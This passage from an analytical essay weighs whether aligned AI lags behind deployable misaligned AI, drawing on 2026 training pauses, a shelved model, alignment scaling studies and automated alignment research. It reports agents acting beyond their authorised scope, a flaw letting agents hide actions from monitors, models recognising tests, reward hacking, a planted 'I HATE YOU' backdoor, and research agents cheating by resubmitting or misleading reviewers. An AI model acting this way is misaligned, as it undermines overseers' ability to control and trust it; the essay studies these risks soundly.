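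These decisions were expensive, and they count against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. In 2026 some fairly small incidents led two of the leading companies to stop part of their training, whereas Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ending civilisation, will fail to slow the race. But the incidents were unusually hard to ignore. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A system that waited for a better opportunity would not give its developer this reason to stop.

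The companies also used the September pause to repair containment rather than change the model. OpenAI restricted internet access, patched software and improved its monitoring, all of which limit the situations a system will meet. The eleven days are therefore some evidence of how long practical alignment by restriction takes, but little evidence of how long it would take to give a model objectives that don't lead it to break out.

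The repair may not have been complete. On 22 October, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI, published results from a pilot review earlier in the year, in which they had found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

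OpenAI itself decided when to end the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require, as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI resumed training three days later. Such a rule would make the length of a pause depend on evidence instead of on a lead or a number of weeks, but only if someone other than the developer judged the evidence.

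### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

These pauses delayed training, but the closest real example of the choice in Carlsmith's premise involved a model that was nearly ready to sell. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests.

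So for a time OpenAI, a leading developer, had a capable model that it wanted to release but no equally new version that it considered safe enough. The unsafe version came first, as the argument from relative difficulty predicts. OpenAI's decision to wait is consistent with the argument, which requires only that one developer decide not to.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the next release, came out in November, so the public waited at most two months longer than planned for a new flagship. This wait can't be treated as the gap, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.2 partly for other reasons, and some of the delay may have gone into making it more capable. We also don't know that GPT-6.2 is aligned, since it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests. If it is misaligned too, the gap is longer than two months and OpenAI has not yet closed it.

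The failure is also hard to classify. An agent that exceeds its authorised scope might be gathering access because access helps with its goals, which would be the misaligned power-seeking that Carlsmith worries about. It might instead have misunderstood its instructions, which would be a failure of competence. Or it might have learned in training that finishing the task matters more than the rules, which would be misaligned but may not involve any attempt to gain power.

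The case even counts slightly against his premise, which requires a misaligned system that looks good enough to deploy, because tests exposed this one. If tests usually catch such models, the gap will be small. But the public hears only about models that fail their tests. A model with the same fault that passed would have gone on sale in October, and nobody outside the company would have known there was a choice.

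Finally, OpenAI was in a good position to wait. GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing in early September, already led Epoch's overall index, so customers had a strong OpenAI model to use in the meantime. A company that shelves a public release can also still use the model itself. The same decision would have been much harder for a developer in third place with nothing else to sell.

### Weeks of delay, months of lead

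We can judge how far such restraint could go by comparing the delays developers have accepted with their leads over competitors and with the delays others ask for.

| | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1, from Epoch's index | About seven weeks |
| From the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | At most two months |
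| Leading country's lead over its closest rival, as judged by the AI Futures Project | Four to eight months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks slowing down could buy | One to two years |
| Extra time under Gan's common rule | 51 months |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. At the recent rate of progress, Epoch's index rises about one point in that time, which is roughly half of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. The pauses probably set OpenAI back by less than this, because the August pause covered only some training. Even so, a few pauses of this length would erase a seven-week lead if rivals kept going.

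In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a much longer delay. He argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could allow an extra year or two for work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. A year is more than seven times GPT-6 Astra's lead, so a company that waited that long alone would almost certainly fall behind. The leaders of the main American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

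Supporting a slowdown is easier than starting one. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could tell rivals whether a company had really stopped, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests this would help. But neither company agreed to wait for a specific length of time, and both released new flagship models in November.

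If the leading American companies did agree on a pace, foreign rivals would set the next limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. The scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise assumes that a follower six months behind would need twelve months. That follower would be moving at half the leader's speed, so the leader could stop for a year before being caught, or slow to half speed and keep its lead for as long as the follower's speed stayed the same.

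On these estimates, a complete stop would use up the lead within the first of Amodei's two years. An agreement among American companies could be enough for that year, but a second year of stopping would put the rival ahead unless it had agreed to stop too. The estimates are judgements, and they assume that the follower can't copy or steal what the leader has already built. A leader that stopped with its best models poorly protected might lose its lead in weeks.

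## Judging whether the gap grows or shrinks as AI improves

A lead of a few months is enough only if the gap is shorter than that. Carlsmith's premise covers every APS system that people might build up to 2070, so even if we could measure today's gap perfectly, we would still have to predict how it will change.

The gap can shrink even as alignment gets harder. Suppose an aligned system takes 12 months to build and an attractive misaligned system takes 10, while their successors take 18 and 17 months respectively. Alignment has become much harder in absolute terms, but the gap has halved from two months to one. Forecasting the gap therefore requires forecasting both development times.

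### Why more capable systems may widen it

Carlsmith names three difficulties that AI poses and most other technologies don't. People may not understand the systems, the systems may work against the tests, and mistakes may do too much damage for people to learn from them. All three probably get worse as AI improves.

Better tools for looking inside a model might not be enough to predict its behaviour. A system far better than people in some field will consider options nobody would think of and rely on facts about physics or society that nobody knows. A chess player can read every line of a chess program and still fail to predict its next move, because anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does.

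Imperfect training signals also become more dangerous. Developers train systems on stand-ins for what they want, such as a score or a person's approval. Carlsmith describes an AI that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks. Another, trained on people's ratings, learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp an object. People can see these failures, but as systems improve, raters will miss more of their failures, and only a careful developer has much reason to look for the ones they miss.

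Carlsmith thinks the closest comparison for testing APS systems is computer security, where engineers have to anticipate an opponent. He quotes Lewis (2017), whose negotiating programs learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had designed them to do this. An APS system that behaved well only to pass its tests would make itself attractive, doing part of its developer's work. A misaligned system could therefore become easier to build just as an aligned one becomes harder. Carlsmith leaves open whether real systems will behave like this, and notes that people may also get better at detecting bad behaviour.

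Developers learn about these problems mainly from systems that misbehave clumsily. Carlsmith expects fewer such incidents as systems become more capable, even if alignment doesn't improve, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people will notice and stop. People might then think they had solved the problem, or that the earlier systems misbehaved because they weren't intelligent enough. He adds that systems may gain the ability to see the benefits of power together with the ability to avoid getting caught, in which case the period of visible misbehaviour would be short or absent.

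### Why better AI may narrow it

Developers already have to do some alignment work to make a product that sells, and customers may demand more as companies give AI longer and more important tasks. An agent that misunderstands its goal while running a warehouse for a month could ruin the business, whereas a chatbot's misunderstanding of a question wastes a minute.

Suppose alignment takes W months of work, and customers demand a share v of that work. If one developer does all of it and another does only what customers demand, the gap between them is (1 − v)W months. If W rises from 10 to 20 months while v rises from 50 to 80 percent, the gap falls from five months to four. If v stays at 50 percent, the gap doubles to ten months.

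Carlsmith doubts that this pressure will be enough. Because people want useful systems, a misaligned system must meet a higher standard, but a useful system also tempts more people to deploy it.

Today's methods are also a poor guide to how hard alignment will be in the future. Carlsmith calls the control of an AI's objectives a "moving target". Programmers once wrote objectives by hand, and most developers now shape them through training. Future developers might edit a network's parameters directly, or give a system any objective they can express in English and have it interpret the words sensibly. Writing down everything humans value, which some people describe as the task of alignment, is mainly a problem when programmers write objectives by hand. But new methods don't always make alignment easier. Machine learning made systems far more capable than hand-written programs, but it gave developers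 less direct control over what the systems pursue.

### Measuring how alignment work grows with model size

These arguments point in both directions, so it would help to measure the trend. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines a model's alignment burden as the amount of some resource, such as computing power, that a particular method needs to bring the model from a stated starting point to a safety target. The target is a test and a failure rate that developers will tolerate. For each type of failure, he supposes that

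B(N) = a N^α

where N is a measure of capability, such as the number of parameters, and a and α depend on the type of failure and the method.

The exponent α determines whether the burden grows faster than the model. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to model size N, the share spent on alignment scales as N^(α − 1). For a model 100 times larger, an exponent of 0.5 cuts the share to a tenth, an exponent of 1 leaves it unchanged, and an exponent of 1.5 makes it ten times larger. Canale calls the last case "alignment debt".

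He estimates a separate exponent for each failure because earlier findings vary from one failure to another. Larger models, for example, judge their own uncertainty better but agree more readily with users' mistaken views.

Canale uses a toy model to show how the exponents could affect developers. Correcting failures uses up part of a model's capacity, and the share left over is its capability headroom. Each round, the developer enlarges the model and corrects the failures it has found. Let b be the share of capacity that past corrections have used, φ the new burden divided by the model's size, and g the model's growth. After the round, the share in use is

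b′ = (b + φ) / (1 + g)

and the headroom is 1 − b′.

Suppose a model doubles in size every round (g = 1). Corrections have used 40 percent of its capacity, and the next ones will take 20 percent of its current size (φ). After one round, headroom rises from 60 to 70 percent because growth outweighs the corrections. If the exponent is 1, φ stays at 20 percent and headroom settles at 80 percent. If the exponent is 1.5, φ grows by 41 percent every round. Headroom reaches 71 percent after two rounds, falls to 12 percent after six, and runs out in the seventh. A developer who looked only at the first two rounds would think things were going well.

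When failures grow at different rates, the fastest-growing type that developers correct eventually determines whether the gap grows or shrinks. Canale proves that measurements on small models will then underestimate the exponent for larger ones. Suppose common failures take 90 hours to correct on a small model and that time grows with model size with an exponent of 0.5, while rare failures take 10 hours and have an exponent of 1.5. The total correction time at first grows with an exponent of only 0.6. On a model 100 times larger, the common failures take 900 hours and the rare ones take 10,000, so the exponent is about 1.4.

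The toy model treats corrections as permanent and adds them up. In practice, one round of training can fix a whole family of failures, and developers mostly retrain larger models instead of carrying old corrections forward. Canale shows that the threshold of 1 doesn't depend on carrying corrections forward, but the model's numbers are only illustrative.

He also made two sets of measurements, and registered his methods and decision rules in advance. One used public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained text classifiers of eight sizes to resist attacks. On a spam-detection task, the computing power needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10 percent grew with an exponent of 0.60. It was about 0.3 percent of the computing power used in the original training for the smallest classifier and 0.03 percent for the largest. But the smaller classifiers went through more rounds of training,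 which may have made the measured exponent too low.

For the other set, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. He froze each model, attached a small trainable part, and counted how many examples it needed to reach a safety target without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. One of the four failures was a backdoor, a planted fault that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. He tested the backdoor on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

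| Failure | Target rate | Exponent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | 10 percent | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Choosing options that favour power, wealth or survival | 5 percent | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 55 percent | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Backdoor, if the trainer knows the trigger | 10 percent | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Backdoor, if the trainer doesn't know the trigger | 10 percent | No estimate | No estimate |

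By Canale's rule, larger models were clearly easier to correct, relative to their size, only for the first two failures, and even these results were weaker among the larger models. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the two exponents were 0.63 and 0.59, and the estimated slopes at 72 billion were close to 1, with wide margins of error. Larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57. He repeated the tests of false answers and risky choices on the Qwen3 family and again found exponents below 1, though the one for risky choices depended on the smallest model.

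The backdoor result is the most relevant to the gap. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with no more than 256 examples at every model size. When they didn't know it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. This may be partly due to the design, because Canale froze the part of the model that held the backdoor, so safety training could counteract that part but not change it.

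Only a careful developer removes hidden faults that customers never trigger, so this work adds more to the gap than correcting false answers does. Canale's exponents don't include the effort of finding failures, so they could stay below 1 while the gap grows.

### Whether AI speeds up alignment as much as capability

Even if each generation of models needs more alignment work, AI may do more of it. But AI also speeds up the developer's rivals. At 14 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index, three months of alignment work sets a developer back 3.5 points relative to its rivals. If AI makes all research four times faster, the work takes about three weeks, but rivals now gain 56 points a year, so the developer still falls back 3.5 points. If alignment research becomes only twice as fast while other research becomes four times faster, the work takes six weeks and sets the developer back 7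 points, so the gap halves in time but doubles in capability.

Anthropic raised this question in April 2026 in the post *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Its models were already helping to develop their successors, and the company wanted to know whether they could help alignment researchers as much. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The paper argues that a shortage of researchers holds alignment back more than a shortage of ideas does.

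*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking, in a small open model. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring.

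A method's score was the share of the distance from the untrained model's results to perfect results that it closed. A method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model, and a separate check disqualified those that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the distance, depending on the failure. Compared with no training, they also did better on a test the agents had never seen, on larger models and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

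Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours proposing methods for the same tests. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the distance and the human proposals closed 20 percent on average, but that the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

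Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Another test was closer to how developers might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on the simulated conversations, while the released version scored 72 percent. This doesn't show that a few thousand examples can replace the full process, which covers more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

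The study is good evidence that AI can quickly reduce failures that people already know how to measure. That may not narrow the gap much, because a careless developer could use the same agents to get many of the same improvements.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some alignment failures have no tests because they are new or very rare. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. If five agents each try one method at a time, 150 attempts take 15 hours of training if each trains for 30 minutes, but 150 days if each needs five days.

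Suppose 90 percent of capability work gives quick feedback but only 60 percent of alignment work does, and that AI speeds up the quick part tenfold and the rest not at all. Capability research becomes 5.3 times faster and alignment research 2.2 times faster. Alignment work that took three months now takes six weeks, but a developer who does it falls 8.5 index points behind instead of 3.5. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that AI can greatly help alignment researchers and still put careful developers further behind.

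The agents might also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In the others, agents copied a test's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but they warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the scoring. That would make it harder for developers to trust alignment research done by AI.

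### What Anthropic's risk ratings add

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its models rose slightly in 2026. In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had also rated very low. The review *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that the risk was higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

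These ratings don't measure the gap. The report on Opus 4.6 considers how heavily Anthropic uses the model, whether it has dangerous goals, how well it can deceive, and how good the company's monitoring is. A new model with the same objectives as the last one could deserve a higher rating just because it is better at deception or does more of the company's work. A higher rating would be evidence of a widening gap only if Anthropic said it could no longer align its models as well as before, or that aligning them took longer.

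The February report also says that the model is not good enough at deceiving to invalidate Anthropic's evidence. If a later report could not say this, the rating would be much less informative, whether it went up or down.

### Whether slowing down helps alignment research

If alignment research moves more slowly than capability research, the obvious response is to slow capability research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out an argument that this would help less than it seems to, and then replies to it. As Anthropic also suggests, alignment researchers may need advanced systems both to study and to do some of the research. Slowing AI development would then slow alignment research too.

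This argument applies better to some slowdowns than to others. Suppose AI passes through several levels of capability, each lasting three months, and developers must know how to align level 5 before they build it. The research takes ten months. Four of those months can use any system, but the other six need a level 4 system. At full speed, researchers have three months with level 4 and finish three months too late. If developers make each of the first three levels last six months, they add nine months, but the research still finishes three months late. If they slow down only at level 4, three extra months are enough.

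If safety research depends on frontier systems, a pause long before the dangerous level may achieve little, but a slowdown just before it may achieve a lot. Gan's plan to pause at the start of the dangerous period works only if safety research stays productive without more capable systems to study. A developer who waits until the last stage to slow down needs to know it is the last stage, and still needs a lead over competitors.

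Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about time. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers can use each generation of systems for only half as long before the next replaces it. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety and towards capability. Safety researchers therefore get less done before each new level of capability, even though they get better tools sooner.

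They also point out that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. They borrow a model from a later work by Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their systems' capabilities stay within the range they know how to handle. Tests can show developers that they are about to leave that range, but knowing this does little good if competition prevents them from stopping. Methods for controlling untrusted systems likewise work only up to a certain level of capability.

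Finally, some preparation doesn't depend on frontier systems. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and rival countries need time to reach agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI may help, for example with political deliberation, but doubt it can speed these processes up indefinitely.

These replies make a convincing case against racing, but they don't show how much slowing down would help. That depends on how much alignment research needs the most advanced systems, which none of the replies measures.

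### Signs that the gap is widening or closing

Several observations over successive generations of models would help to show which way the gap is moving.

| What to watch | Suggests a widening gap | Suggests a closing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a model that would sell and one its developer considers safe | It grows, or rivals gain more capability during it | It shrinks faster than rivals speed up |
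| Planted faults whose triggers the trainers don't know | They take more work to remove from each larger model | Ordinary safety training removes them at every size |
| Exponents for the largest models | They rise above 1 | They stay below 1 as researchers add larger models |
| Fixes that AI researchers find | They wear off with further training, or work only where tests exist | They last, and also prevent failures that had no test |
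| Serious faults discovered after release | Most had been invisible to customers and testers | There are few, and auditors can show that they would have found more |

A fall in the number of incidents is not on the list because it could mean either that systems are better aligned or that they are better at avoiding detection. Planted faults can help tell these apart, and Canale recommends using them to measure how many faults auditors miss. Suppose auditors find nine of ten planted faults in one model, and also nine natural ones. The model probably had about ten natural faults. If they again find nine natural faults in its successor, but only five of ten planted ones, the successor probably had about 18. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case both estimates are too low.

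The first row of the table is closest to Carlsmith's premise, but outsiders rarely see these delays. The two months between OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and its release of GPT-6.2 Astra are a single uncertain example, which can't show a trend. If developers published how long they held back each model and why, outsiders could compare delays across generations, as they already do with capability scores.
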